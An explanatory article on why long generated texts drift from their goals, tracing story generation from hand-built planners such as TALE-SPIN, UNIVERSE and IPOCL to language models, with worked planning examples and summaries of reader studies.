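# Why long generated texts drift from their goals: lessons from story generation research

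## How story generators and language models work

In automated story generation, a computer program produces a fictional story from a small input, such as a premise and an ending. Researchers have built such programs since at least the early 1970s. The older ones search for a chain of events that leads to a chosen outcome. Most current ones rely on large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. With both kinds, thousands of later choices have to serve an aim stated once at the start. Goal drift occurs when text or behaviour departs from that aim.

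In Coyote Tracks' *Creative Writing and AI's Failure Modes*, a technical writer who also writes fiction describes a clear example of this drift. The writer ran a script in which Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, outlines a novel and then writes it chapter by chapter. The writer asked for a story about an elf princess who becomes queen after her mother and sisters die in a suspicious accident. The outline ended chapter 1 with the news of those deaths, but in the chapter the model wrote, the Queen is alive and announces that the King has died. Chapter 2 opens beside the caskets of the Queen and the sisters, as planned, and never mentions the King. Chapters 2, 3 and 4 all introduce the princess's handmaiden with the same paragraph. The model made these mistakes even though the script gave it the outline and every finished chapter each time.

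Models newer than Claude 3 Haiku have failed in similar ways. *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, a 2026 work on erratic output length, describes a model that was asked for a 40-day diary but wrote a fantasy story that jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 narrate the film *Iron Man* to a simulated player who tried to break the plot. In this one-film comparison, the model kept the story going for 73 turns but completed only one of the 13 plot steps, while a human narrator completed all 13 in 19 turns. *A Survey on LLMs for Story Generation*, by Teleki, Dong and colleagues, lists drift, contradiction of earlier details and abandoned plot arcs as the usual failings of models that write without explicit guidance.

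Stories are a convenient test of whether a program keeps to an aim, because the aim can be written in a sentence, the output is long, and a reader can inspect every step. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, including 395 that fix both the beginning and the ending. One such story must open at a spring party where a young man meets a new girl, and close with him in a moonlit quad, having decided whether to tell her about his ex. A reader can easily check whether the story reaches that ending, but Li and colleagues counted contradictions inside the stories, so their scores don't measure this. Ma and colleagues call interactive narrative a "controlled and auditable testbed" for the wider problem of honouring earlier commitments while new requests keep coming in. They compare it to a program that writes software and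 has to add a feature without breaking what already works.

### Story, plot and coherence

A narrative recounts a sequence of events that belong together. In *Narrative Planning* (2010), Riedl and Young reserve the word *story* for a narrative with a plot that aims at some effect on its audience. The plot is the main events and the causes and purposes that connect them. Scholars of narrative also distinguish the fabula, the events as they happen in the story world, from the sjuzhet, the selection and order in which a narrator presents them. In an example from Mark Riedl's 2021 primer in The Gradient, *An Introduction to AI Story Generation*, John leaves his house, arrives at the White House three hours later and mutters about the traffic jam. He must have sat in a car in between, though no sentence mentions it. Older story generators mostly produced a fabula and treated the prose as a separate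 task. A language model produces prose directly, and the reader has to infer the fabula from it.

A text is coherent when cause and purpose connect its events, so that a reader can follow them as one whole. "Cause" here includes any event that makes a later one possible. If a car crashes after a wheel falls off, the causes include both the lost wheel and the driver turning on the ignition. Readers depend on these connections. Riedl and Young cite a 1985 study by Trabasso and Sperry, which found that people's recall of an event correlated with whether it belonged to a causal chain ending in the story's outcome.

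A coherent story can still miss its goal. In the first chapter of the elf novel, a king dies, his daughters hear of it, and the youngest worries about the crown. These events fit together reasonably well, but the king's death is not the one the plan called for. The second chapter returns to the plan, but nothing in the story explains the deaths it opens with. A consistency error is a different problem, in which a passage contradicts something the same text established earlier. A story can contain several consistency errors and still end where its author wanted.

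### The planning problem

The older research tradition precisely defined the problem of getting a story to a given ending. A state is a list of facts about the story world at one moment. The problem consists of an initial state *I*, a goal *G* that describes what must be true when the story ends, and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can take place, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

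A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. Starting from *s*₀ = *I*, each action changes the current state into the next one, so that *a*₁ leads from *s*₀ to *s*₁, *a*₂ from *s*₁ to *s*₂, and so on. The plan solves the problem if two things are true:

- the preconditions of every action hold in the state just before it;
- *G* holds in the final state *s*ₙ.

*Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (Wang and Kreminski, 2025) uses a small spy story from the planning literature, in which a secret agent has to collect the items needed to get past checkpoints, find a mastermind and kill him. Suppose, to simplify, that the agent needs papers to pass the guards and that a gun lies beyond them. *I* then includes the facts that the agent is outside and the mastermind is alive, and *G* is that the mastermind is dead. One solution is to pick up the papers, pass the guards, pick up the gun, walk to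 the mastermind and shoot him. If the first two actions are swapped, the plan fails because the agent reaches the guards without papers. A computer can check for this kind of failure without literary judgement, and Wang and Kreminski used a logic solver to check plans written by language models.

Their original version of the spy story has two characters, six locations and two objects, which yield 44 possible actions and 19 yes-or-no facts. Those facts allow 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations, although many of them make no sense (the agent cannot stand in two rooms at once). Even a toy story therefore requires an organised search. A story planner is a program that does this search, and some planners can guarantee that any plan they return reaches *G*. The guarantee covers only the outcome. Riedl and Young point out that an ordinary planner does not check whether a character would have any reason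 to do what the plan requires, so they ask for a sequence of actions that is believable as well as sound.

### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

A language model gives each token a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same prompt yields a different story each time. An 8,000-word story usually takes more than 8,000 rounds of this process.

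Users can adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The agent opened the", and the model gives *door* 60%, *letter* 30% and *window* 10%. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to roughly 69%, 26% and 5%, making the most likely word even more likely. Li and colleagues describe 0.7 as a common choice in practice, together with two cut-offs. Top-k, set at 20, discards all but the 20 most likely tokens. Top-p, set at 0.95, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to add up to at least 95%.

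The context is the text that a model can read when it produces its next token. It normally holds the prompt, the story so far and anything else the surrounding software supplies, up to a maximum length. Designers of writing systems differ a good deal in what they include. The elf novel's script gave the model every earlier chapter. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) instead prompt the model for each chapter with the original request, the full outline and a compact record of the story's situation, but none of the earlier prose.

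The requested ending is also part of the model's context. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) gives a formula for writing a story segment by segment with an unmodified model, *x*ₜ₊₁ ∼ *q*(· | *x*₀:ₜ, *c*). The next segment is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on everything written so far and on the instructions *c*. As part of *c*, the requested ending can make some continuations much more likely than others. But the procedure has no step like a planner's test of whether *G* holds. This does not settle whether a model that writes this way can look ahead.

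### Training, and what an agent adds

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a request for a story with another request, as if the text were a list of writing exercises. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks.

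Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the output that developers want. These are usually requests paired with good answers, but they can also be whole novels. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarised about 6,000 public-domain books at several levels of detail and trained a model to work in reverse, from a prompt, through increasingly detailed plans, to the book's own text. They did this partly because, in their account, instruction-tuned assistants write fiction that over-explains characters' motives and resolves conflicts too directly.

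In preference optimisation, people or another model judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Tambwekar and colleagues applied this to story endings in 2019. As Riedl explains in The Gradient, they grouped the verbs in a collection of stories by their distance from a goal event, then rewarded the model when its continuation used a verb from the next group closer to the goal.

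An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a series of steps, using tools and reading the results. Wan and Chen's novel-writing system is an example. For each chapter, the model can search or reread earlier chapters, submit a draft, and correct factual errors in what it has already written. It must then update the record of the story. A separate program counts the words in each draft and sends it back if the total is outside the permitted range. This check is important because models can miss a requested length, even though length is about the simplest goal a user can set. When Wan and Chen asked for a 10,000-word story in a single pass, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the requested length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

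### From hand-built planners to neural models

Riedl identifies the earliest known story generator as a 1960 program by Grimes that used a hand-written grammar. Few details of it survive. The handbook entry *Story Generator Algorithms* starts instead with Sheldon Klein's Novel Writer of 1973, which reputedly produced 2,100-word murder mysteries in less than 19 seconds. Its stories differed only in who murdered whom, with what and why, and who found out. TALE-SPIN gave characters their own goals in 1977, and in the 1990s researchers gave planning the formal structure described above. All these programs depended on knowledge that researchers had encoded by hand. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers turned to neural networks that learn from collections of text. Early networks tended to produce random-looking sequences if their training stories were too varied. Larger models such as GPT-2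 and GPT-3 could use more of the preceding text and rambled less.

In a 2021 article in The Gradient, Riedl weighed what neural story generators had gained and lost compared with earlier systems. He had spent nearly two decades in the field and admitted a bias towards his own group's work. Neural networks could tell stories about far more topics, he wrote, because they learned from text. He thought that in exchange researchers had set aside much of what they knew about how readers understand stories, along with the ability to reason over structured knowledge. In his view, larger models had only postponed an inevitable "coherence collapse".

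This verdict is now dated, since the largest models Riedl considered were GPT-3 and its contemporaries. In 2025 Wang and Kreminski wrote that generated stories had become considerably more coherent and more faithful to the prompt, though they still saw noticeable deficiencies. In 2026 Wan and Chen reported stories of up to 100,000 words with no noticeable drop in consistency or writing quality as length grew. Their system does this with a fixed outline and an explicit record of characters, past events and unkept promises, which restores some of the structure whose loss Riedl regretted.

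## The author's goal and the characters' goals

The goal *G* in the planning problem does not specify who wants the story to end that way. This rarely matters outside fiction, because an ordinary planner works for one agent or a cooperating team, all of whom want the result. It matters a great deal in fiction, where a murder story needs a victim but the victim does not normally want to die.

Riedl and Young therefore separate the author's goal from the characters' goals. The author goal is the outcome the author wants the story to reach, whether or not any character wants it. A character goal is an outcome that a character appears to pursue. A fictional character has no mind to inspect, so the test is whether a reader can infer the goal from the character's behaviour. A character may take up a goal partway through the story and drop it before the end.

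### The princess in the tower

Riedl and Young's example has a king, a knight and a princess, who live in a castle with a tower. The author wants the story to end with the princess locked in the tower and the king dead. A plain planner can return this plan:

1. The princess kills the king.
2. The princess locks herself in the tower.

The plan is correct because both actions are possible when they happen and *G* holds at the end. As a story, it is baffling because nothing explains why she does either thing. In another two-step plan, the king locks the princess in the tower and the knight kills the king. Readers can make sense of that one by assuming that she angered the king and that the knight is avenging her. But nothing in a plain planner favors this plan, because both plans reach *G* in two steps.

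A longer plan can supply the reasons. The princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes to her, she refuses, he locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. When she refuses, the king acquires a new goal, punishing her. No character wants everything in the author goal. The princess presumably doesn't want to be in the tower, and the king doesn't want to die.

Riedl and Young considered two simple ways of getting a planner to produce stories like this. One is to forbid awkward actions, for instance with a rule that princesses cannot kill kings. That rule would also exclude a story in which the king attacks the princess and she kills him in self-defense. The other is to have the planner explore believable-looking plans first. This improves the odds, but the planner still stops at the first plan that reaches *G*, and it may find a short, senseless plan before a long, sensible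 one. They instead changed what counts as a finished plan, using a record of each character's goal and actions that they call a frame of commitment.

### TALE-SPIN and its mis-spun tales

TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan described in his 1976 doctoral dissertation at Yale, generated short animal stories in the manner of Aesop by working from the characters' goals. Ryan divides its procedure into four steps in *Story generation then and now*. First, the program sets up a world of characters, objects and natural laws. Second, it gives a character a problem that the user picks from a list, such as hunger or thirst. Third, it works backwards from the solution to find a plan. Fourth, it carries out the plan forwards, updating the facts of the world after every event.

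In one of TALE-SPIN's simplest stories, John Bear is hungry. To eat berries he must have them, and to have them he must be near them, so he walks to a bush, takes the blueberries, eats them and is no longer very hungry. Stories become more complicated when a plan depends on beliefs or on other characters. TALE-SPIN recorded what each character believed separately from what was true, so a bear could walk to a tree for honey that was not there. Whether a bird would help the bear depended on whether she liked him or owed him a favour.

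Fisher's *Lecture on AI Story Telling* gives a small example in the same style. Joe Bear wants honey. Irving Bird has honey and wants a worm, and there is a worm in Joe's cave. These facts match a script for trading, so Joe asks for honey, Irving asks for a worm, and they swap. If Irving wanted nothing, the script would not apply and they would not trade. The ending follows from the starting facts, and no step checks whether anyone intended it.

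An author could still get a particular story out of TALE-SPIN by choosing those starting facts carefully. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*, notes that one of the program's three modes fixed the world in advance to guarantee a certain story. In that mode the author's intention shaped the set-up, but the program still reasoned only about characters.

Meehan published several of his program's failures, known as mis-spun tales, which show what happens when a rule is missing. In one, Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find honey. Irving refuses to tell him, so Joe offers him a worm in exchange. Joe doesn't know where to find a worm, so he asks Irving, who refuses again. Joe then offers to bring Irving a worm if Irving will tell him where to find a worm, and the story repeats this bargain forever. The program didn't check whether a character already had the goal it was about to give him, so finding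 a worm became a step towards finding a worm. Meehan fixed the problem by adding the check.

Another tale was supposed to be "The Fox and the Crow", the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its cheese. Meehan had supplied the rules that a character opens its mouth to sing and that anything held in the mouth then falls. But another rule made characters eat any food they had, so the crow ate the cheese and left the fox with nothing to do. Meehan fixed this by making the crow not hungry.

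The crow's reasoning was sound, unlike the bear's, because a hungry crow with cheese ought to eat it. The story failed to meet the author's goal, which existed only in Meehan's head. He had to pursue that goal by hand, adjusting the crow's appetite before the story began.

### Dehn's argument for the author

Dehn (1981), in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, argued that a story generator should simulate an author's mind instead of a world. Her main example is *The Empire Strikes Back*, in which Princess Leia and Han Solo take refuge with Lando, an old friend of Solo's. A viewer would say they went to him because they needed somewhere to hide while they repaired their ship. For a world simulation to produce this visit, someone would have to specify Lando, his dishonesty, and Solo's partial trust in him before any action began. Lando would then have no role until the ship happened to break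 down.

Dehn found it more plausible that an author invents Lando when she needs him. The author wants Solo out of the action for a while so that Luke Skywalker can be the hero and later rescue him. She adds the friendship and the broken ship afterwards to justify what she has already decided.

In Dehn's account, characters want things to go well for themselves and the people they care about, while the author wants a good story. The author can make a character lose without being that character's rival, because she does not live in the story world and has nothing to win there. She achieves many connected goals through the finished story, but readers cannot see those goals directly.

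She illustrated this with a story about a shy man who takes a job as a door-to-door salesman and succeeds by mailing form letters instead of visiting homes. The author wants the story to be plausible, which gives her narrower goals. She has to explain why a shy man would take such a job, so she makes his mother fall ill and need expensive treatment. She also has to explain how he thinks of the letters, so she adds an earlier episode in which he answers job advertisements by mail. The man does not want his mother to be ill, so reasoning from his wishes would not have led to her illness.

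Dehn called arranging a world so that things work out interestingly "tricky business", but she didn't show that a simulation can't reach a good ending. She also had no stories to compare with Meehan's, because her own program, AUTHOR, was still under development. Her argument is most convincing when a story has to reach a particular ending. A simulator reaches that ending only if someone has already worked out which starting facts lead to it, which is much of the work of making up the story.

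### How UNIVERSE divided up an author goal

Michael Lebowitz built UNIVERSE, a program based on author goals, at Columbia University. It produced plot outlines for soap operas, with many examples adapted from the American serial *Days of Our Lives*. *Story Telling as Planning and Learning* (Lebowitz, 1985) describes the program in detail. Lebowitz shared Dehn's view of author goals but not her view of how to build a world. As *Story Generator Algorithms* points out, he created a cast of characters before the plot, whereas Dehn's author invents characters as the plot requires them.

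One common author goal in UNIVERSE was *churn*, keeping two lovers apart by putting obstacles in their way. The lovers don't want this. In *Planning Stories*, Lebowitz (1987) justified the choice by saying that characters who follow only their own goals will probably behave believably but not interestingly.

UNIVERSE achieved author goals by means of plot fragments, which are reusable pieces of plot. A fragment lists the roles to fill, the conditions that the characters must meet, the author goals it serves and a series of subgoals. By 1987 the library held about 65 of them. The program repeated a short cycle:

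1. Pick an author goal that is not waiting for another goal.
2. Find the plot fragments that should achieve it with suitable characters.
3. Choose one, preferring a fragment that also serves another pending goal.
4. Add its subgoals to the pending goals, update the characters' traits and relationships, and print any events.

The fragment *forced-marriage* serves the goal of churning two lovers. It needs a man, a woman, the woman's husband and a parent of the husband whose score for niceness is below −5. When Lebowitz asked UNIVERSE to churn Neil and Liz, who was married to Tony, the program chose this fragment over a lovers' quarrel or a problem at work. It cast Tony's father, Stephano, as the nasty parent and then worked through the subgoals in order:

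| Subgoal | Result |
|---|---|
| Threaten the woman | Stephano threatens Liz |
| Have her leave her lover | Liz tells Neil that she doesn't love him |
| Have someone worry about him | Marlena worries about Neil |
| Involve him with someone else | Daphne seduces Neil |
| Get rid of the parent | Renee tries to kill Stephano |
| End the unhappy marriage | Liz and Tony divorce |
| Churn the lovers again, or bring them together | The program tries to bring them together and finds "no acceptable plans" |

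Almost every event serves a different purpose for the author than for the characters. Daphne's seduction of Neil, for instance, makes things harder for the lovers later. In the television plot that the example is based on, Stephano threatens Liz because he wants her to give him a grandson. The fragment leaves out this motive and requires only that the parent be unpleasant.

Lebowitz ran the program again with a second author goal, to get Neil together with Renee. This time UNIVERSE cast Renee as the seducer, which served both goals. Because she was now involved in the seduction, the program gave the attempted murder to a character called Alex.

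Both runs reached the same dead end. By then UNIVERSE had kept the lovers apart, as requested, but it had told six events of a story that it could not continue as planned. The program printed events as it went, without first checking that it could achieve every later subgoal. Lebowitz accepted this because soap operas have no fixed ending, their human writers also get stuck, and a program can often make a new plan from the point where it got stuck. He still thought UNIVERSE probably went too far in this direction, and he left open how far ahead a program should plan before it starts telling the story. A language model that writes a story straight through faces a similar difficulty, because it fixes the early events before the later ones exist.

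### Simulating characters or planning for the author

In a simulation, each character's next action is determined by that character's situation. If the rules are adequate, every action has a reason within the story, and events obey the world's laws. However, the author gives up control over the ending. In The Gradient, Riedl warns that simulation offers few guarantees about what happens once the characters start to act. Riedl and Young cite the work of Cavazza and colleagues, in which each character planned towards its own goals. The outcome depended heavily on the characters' initial positions and goals, and a poor choice of these could produce a story without conflict.

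Simulation does not even guarantee consistent characters. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, describes a TALE-SPIN story in which Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. George gains nothing by answering, so the program checks how kind he is, finds that he is somewhat kind, and has him decide to answer. But the procedure that produces his answer receives no record of why he is giving it. It checks separately whether he feels deceptive towards Arthur, finds that he does, and has him lie. Each step is reasonable given the information available to it, but together they make George lie to Arthur after deciding to answer him out of kindness.

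Planning from the author's side lets a program consider the whole story when choosing each action. Any plan that a sound planner returns will reach the author goal. Without an additional mechanism, however, the characters can behave erratically or seem to conspire to produce the ending, even when they are supposed to be enemies. The princess does both when she kills the king and locks herself up.

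UNIVERSE shows that adopting author goals is not enough for the guarantee. A program also has to complete the plan before it settles on the early events.

Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both methods. Ryan argues that future systems should combine TALE-SPIN's close tracking of characters with patterns imposed from above. Riedl and Young kept a central planner but wanted its characters to look as if a simulation had produced them. Other groups kept the simulation and added a drama manager, a program that steers the characters towards a well-formed story.

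### Where the distinction is hard to apply

If the king fights back, he is working directly against the author goal. Riedl and Young allow characters to resist the outcome, but the king's resistance is part of a plan in which the knight's victory is already fixed. In a simulation, the outcome would be open, and a king with a good enough plan might live. The fight can look the same to a reader in both cases, so a convincing struggle doesn't show that the ending was ever in doubt.

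A change in the author's goal is harder to handle. For example, after the king locks up the princess, the author might decide that she should escape and the king should survive. Riedl and Young's planner takes a single fixed outcome from a human author, so a changed ending is a new problem that starts from the current state. Dehn, by contrast, treats revising goals as a large part of writing and considers finding better goals more important than achieving the current one. But most of her examples make a vague goal more specific, which is a smaller change than replacing the ending.

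Comparing the first plan with the finished text therefore can't show whether a story has drifted from its goal. A story that spares the king has drifted if the author still wanted him dead, but not if the author decided to let him live. Whether it counts as drift depends on who had the authority to change the goal and whether they used it. Dehn's program was meant to be the author and could revise its own goals. A language model writing to a user's request may do so only if the user allows it.

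In role-play, a single writer handles both the author's goal and the character's. Suppose a user asks a language model to play the king in a scene that must end with his death. The king's death is the author goal, set by the user, and his wish to live is a character goal. The model should have the king plead, bargain and fight, but still die. It fails the user if the king talks his way out of dying or if he lets the knight kill him for no reason. If the user had asked only for a faithful portrayal of the king, with no fixed ending, his survival would not be a failure.

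In *The Gradient*, Riedl mentions a related idea from research on simulated characters, modeling the actor (Sean Connery) instead of the character (James Bond). An actor can make choices for the good of the story that the character would never make. The language model in this example is in the actor's position. Unlike a story planner, however, it need not store the author goal and the character goals separately. Its context contains both the instruction and the king's lines. A reader can still distinguish what the user requested from what the king appears to want, but cannot tell from this which had more influence on a given sentence.

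The user's words can be ambiguous too. If the user is playing the princess and writes "Spare him!", the princess may be speaking, or the user, as author, may be changing the ending. A model that treats the princess's plea as an instruction will save the king and fail to meet an author goal that the user never withdrew.

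## How a story planner guarantees the ending

A story planner takes one fixed author goal and returns either a plan that reaches it or nothing. Much story planning research builds on partial-order causal-link (POCL) planning, which works backwards from the ending. The planner finds something the ending needs, adds an event that provides it, and then does the same for whatever that event needs.

Riedl and Young define a POCL plan as a tuple of four sets, ⟨*S*, *B*, *O*, *L*⟩:

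- *S* contains the steps, which in a story are the events.
- *B* contains the bindings, which assign characters and objects to the roles in each event.
- *O* contains the orderings, each of the form *s*₁ < *s*₂, meaning that *s*₁ comes before *s*₂.
- *L* contains the causal links. A link from *s*₁ to *s*₂ through *p* records that *s*₁ establishes the condition *p*, which *s*₂ needs.

The order is partial because the planner adds an ordering only when the plan needs one. Two events that don't affect each other can stay unordered, and the story works whichever comes first.

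### The algorithm

The planner begins with two dummy steps, Start and End. Start has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial state. End has no effects, and its preconditions are the facts in the author goal. The planner can therefore treat the ending like any other event with preconditions.

An open condition is a precondition that no causal link yet covers. At first the only open conditions are those of End. The planner then repeats these steps:

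1. Pick an open condition *p* of some step *s*.
2. Choose an event that makes *p* true. It can be a new event or one already in the plan, including Start.
3. Record a causal link from that event to *s*, place the event before *s*, and assign its roles. If the event is new, add its preconditions to the open conditions.
4. Check for threats. An event threatens a causal link if it could happen between the two linked events and would make the linked condition false. Remove each threat.
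5. Stop when no open conditions or threats remain.

The planner has three ways to remove a threat. Promotion moves the threatening event after the event that needs the condition. Demotion moves it before the event that establishes the condition. Separation restricts who can fill the event's roles so that it no longer undoes the condition, for example by ruling out the king as the victim of a killing. If no event can supply a condition or the orderings contradict each other, the planner backtracks by undoing an earlier choice and trying another.

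The guarantee follows from the two stopping conditions. In any order of events that respects *O*, a causal link connects each precondition of an event to an earlier event that made it true, and no event in between makes it false. The precondition is therefore true when the event that needs it takes place. The same reasoning applies to End, whose preconditions are the author goal.

### The tower story, worked through

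The tower story from the previous section must end with the princess locked in the tower and the king dead. Three simplified actions are enough to plan this ending. "Free" means not locked in the tower, and "dead" means not alive.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lock (jailer, prisoner) | The jailer is alive; the prisoner is free | The prisoner is locked up |
| Kill (killer, victim) | The killer is alive and free; the victim is alive | The victim is dead |
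| Release (rescuer, prisoner) | The rescuer is alive and free; the prisoner is locked up | The prisoner is free |

At Start, the king, the knight and the princess are all alive and free. End has two open conditions, and the planner picks the princess's imprisonment first. It adds a Lock event with the king as jailer, which brings two open conditions of its own. Start already satisfies both. For the king's death, the planner adds a Kill event with the knight as killer, and Start satisfies its three preconditions as well. The plan now has seven causal links:

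| Condition | Needed by | Established by |
|---|---|---|
| The princess is locked up | End | Lock |
| The king is dead | End | Kill |
| The king is alive | Lock | Start |
| The princess is free | Lock | Start |
| The knight is alive | Kill | Start |
| The knight is free | Kill | Start |
| The king is alive | Kill | Start |

No conditions are open, but the plan doesn't yet specify whether Lock or Kill comes first. If Kill came first, the king would be dead before he could lock up the princess, so Kill threatens the link that requires him to be alive for Lock. Demotion would put Kill before Start, which is impossible. The planner therefore uses promotion, adding Lock < Kill to *O* so that the king locks up the princess before the knight kills him.

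When the princess is both the jailer and the killer, the same procedure produces the senseless plan from the previous section. Locking herself up would stop her from killing the king, so the planner puts the killing first.

Suppose the author keeps the ending but wants the princess to kill the king herself after he has locked her up. She must be free for Kill to happen. She was free at Start, but Lock comes between Start and Kill and ends her freedom. The planner therefore adds a Release event in which the knight frees her. Release can happen only if she is already locked up, and Lock meets that condition.

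Release also undoes something the ending needs. The plan has a causal link from Lock to End through "the princess is locked up", and Release falls between them and makes that condition false. Release cannot move after End, because nothing can. It cannot move before Lock either, because the knight cannot free a princess who is not locked up. The planner has to backtrack. It deletes the link from Lock to End, which reopens the ending's condition, and adds a second Lock event with the knight as jailer. That event would stop the princess from killing the king if it came too early, so the planner places it after Kill. The finished plan has four events:

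1. The king locks the princess in the tower.
2. The knight releases her.
3. She kills the king.
4. The knight locks her in the tower.

The check detects the problem as soon as Release enters the plan, because a causal link already connects the princess's imprisonment to the ending. A program that writes from beginning to end without such links can free her in the middle of the story and have no way to detect that the ending now lacks a condition.

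### Giving every action a motive

The knight in this plan frees the princess and later locks her up again, without a reason for either action. A POCL planner accepts the plan. Riedl and Young extended the method so that it also requires motives. Their planner, IPOCL (Intent-Driven Partial Order Causal Link), adds a fifth set, *C*, to the plan to hold the frames of commitment.

Formally, a frame of commitment has five parts, ⟨*S*′, *P*, *a*, *g*ₐ, *s*𝒻⟩. In the plan *P*, the character *a* performs the events *S*′ to achieve the goal *g*ₐ, and the final event *s*𝒻 achieves it. An event called the motivating step must give the character this goal before the character does anything to pursue it. For example, if the princess refuses the king's proposal, her refusal can be the motivating step for a frame in which the king wants her locked up. The initial state can supply the goal instead, so a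 villain may want power from the outset.

An event that belongs to no frame is an orphan. Accidents, involuntary reactions and forces of nature need no motive, and Riedl and Young call these happenings. A plan is complete if it passes three tests:

1. Every precondition of every event has been established.
2. No threats to causal links remain.
3. Every event belongs to a frame of commitment, unless it is a happening.

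A POCL planner applies only the first two. The plan in which the princess kills the king and locks herself up passes those but fails the third because both of its events are orphans.

IPOCL does not need a list of the characters' goals in advance. When it adds an event, it can choose one of the event's effects as the character's goal. In one example, the author wants the President of the United States to become corrupt, so the planner adds a bribe from a villain. The bribe also gives the villain control over the President, and IPOCL chooses that control as the villain's goal. The villain needs money for the bribe and coerces a hero into handing it over. The coercion is at first an orphan, meaning that it belongs to no character's frame. IPOCL then places it in the villain's frame, because it leads the hero to give the money that makes the bribe possible. If the planner can't place an orphan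 in a frame this way, it has to backtrack.

### Did readers notice the difference?

Riedl and Young gave POCL and IPOCL the same version of *Aladdin*, which had to end with King Jafar married to Jasmine and the genie dead. POCL produced a story with ten events. IPOCL's story had the same ten and three more that supplied motives. In the three extra events, Jafar orders Aladdin to fetch the magic lamp, Jafar commands the genie to make Jasmine love him, and the genie frightens Aladdin, who then wants to kill it.

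The researchers randomly assigned 32 computer science undergraduates to read one story or the other. The students then rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin slew the dragon, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). The researchers had already sorted the answers into good and poor ones using QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories. If a story makes its characters' motives clear, readers should rate the good answers near 4 and the poor ones near 1.

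| Story | Mean rating of good answers (standard deviation) | Mean rating of poor answers (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| IPOCL | 3.20 (0.17) | 1.19 (0.14) |
| POCL | 2.99 (0.46) | 1.30 (0.18) |

Both differences were in the predicted direction, but in one-tailed t-tests only the difference for poor answers was significant at the usual 0.05 level (*t* = 1.87, *p* < 0.05). The difference for good answers narrowly missed that threshold (*t* = 1.68, *p* < 0.0585).

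Riedl and Young call this strong evidence that the IPOCL story helped readers understand the characters, but the effects are small and the study compared only one story from each planner. The IPOCL story was also longer and included explicit statements of motive, such as that Jafar wants to marry Jasmine. These statements may have helped readers understand the characters. Riedl and Young doubted that length or the statements explained the result, but they didn't test a version that controlled for either.

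### Letting characters fail

In IPOCL, every character who adopts a goal achieves it, which is a serious limitation for fiction. A hero can reverse a villain's success later but cannot foil the villain's plan partway through. *CPOCL*, by Ware and Young, introduced a planner that allows plans to fail. *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level* (Ware, Young and colleagues, 2014) describes it in full.

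CPOCL marks each event as executed or non-executed. A non-executed event is one that a character intends but never carries out. It cannot establish a condition for an executed event, so nothing that happens in the story depends on it. The planner can therefore leave some threats in place. If one event would undo a condition that another needs, and at least one of the two is non-executed, the clash becomes a conflict in the story and the ending is still guaranteed.

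In the paper's Western example, a snake bites a boy named Timmy. His father, Hank, steals medicine from the general store and intends to ride home and heal him. The sheriff kills Hank in a shootout, and the shopkeeper takes the medicine back. The plan includes Hank's intended healing of Timmy as a non-executed event, with a causal link showing that this event requires the medicine. A POCL planner would have to remove the threat to that link, but CPOCL keeps the threat because it is part of the drama.

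The same device can represent the king's resistance in the tower story. His wish to stay alive becomes a non-executed step at the end of the plan, and the killing threatens it.

Ware and colleagues also define measures that an author can use to request a kind of conflict. One is balance, which compares each side's chances of success. Another is directness, which is how close the opponents are, physically or by family ties. When they asked for the shortest story with an evenly balanced conflict, the planner returned a shootout. When they asked for maximum directness, Hank escaped the sheriff but was bitten himself, and had to choose whether to use the medicine on himself or his son.

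The researchers tested their definitions on readers in two studies. In the first, 27 people listed the conflicts they saw in up to three stories. CPOCL's list included every conflict that enough readers agreed on, but also some that most readers did not report. For example, the sheriff plans to take the medicine from Hank at the store, and Hank plans to leave. CPOCL counts this as a conflict because its "take" action names a location, but a reader may assume that the sheriff could take the medicine somewhere else. In the second study, 30 people ranked four stories on four measures, and the formulas matched the most popular ranking on three. The researchers wrote the stories for both studies themselves, so the results support their definition of conflict but do not show that readers enjoy the planner's stories more.

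### Making the plot pass through chosen events

Fixing the ending leaves the middle open, and a planner that looks for short plans will tend to go straight to the goal. In *Controlling Narrative Generation with Planning Trajectories*, Porteous and Cavazza point out that this suits robots and logistics better than stories, where mistakes and detours can be more interesting. Their method lets a writer list facts that must become true along the way and specify the order of some of them. In *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning*, Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues call these trajectory goals, and use "outcome goals" for those that describe the ending.

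Trajectory goals are similar to landmarks, which planning researchers define as facts that must become true in every solution. In the tower story, the princess's imprisonment is a landmark for her release, because no one can free her unless she is imprisoned. The facts an author chooses as trajectory goals need not be landmarks. The story could reach its ending without them, but the planner still requires them.

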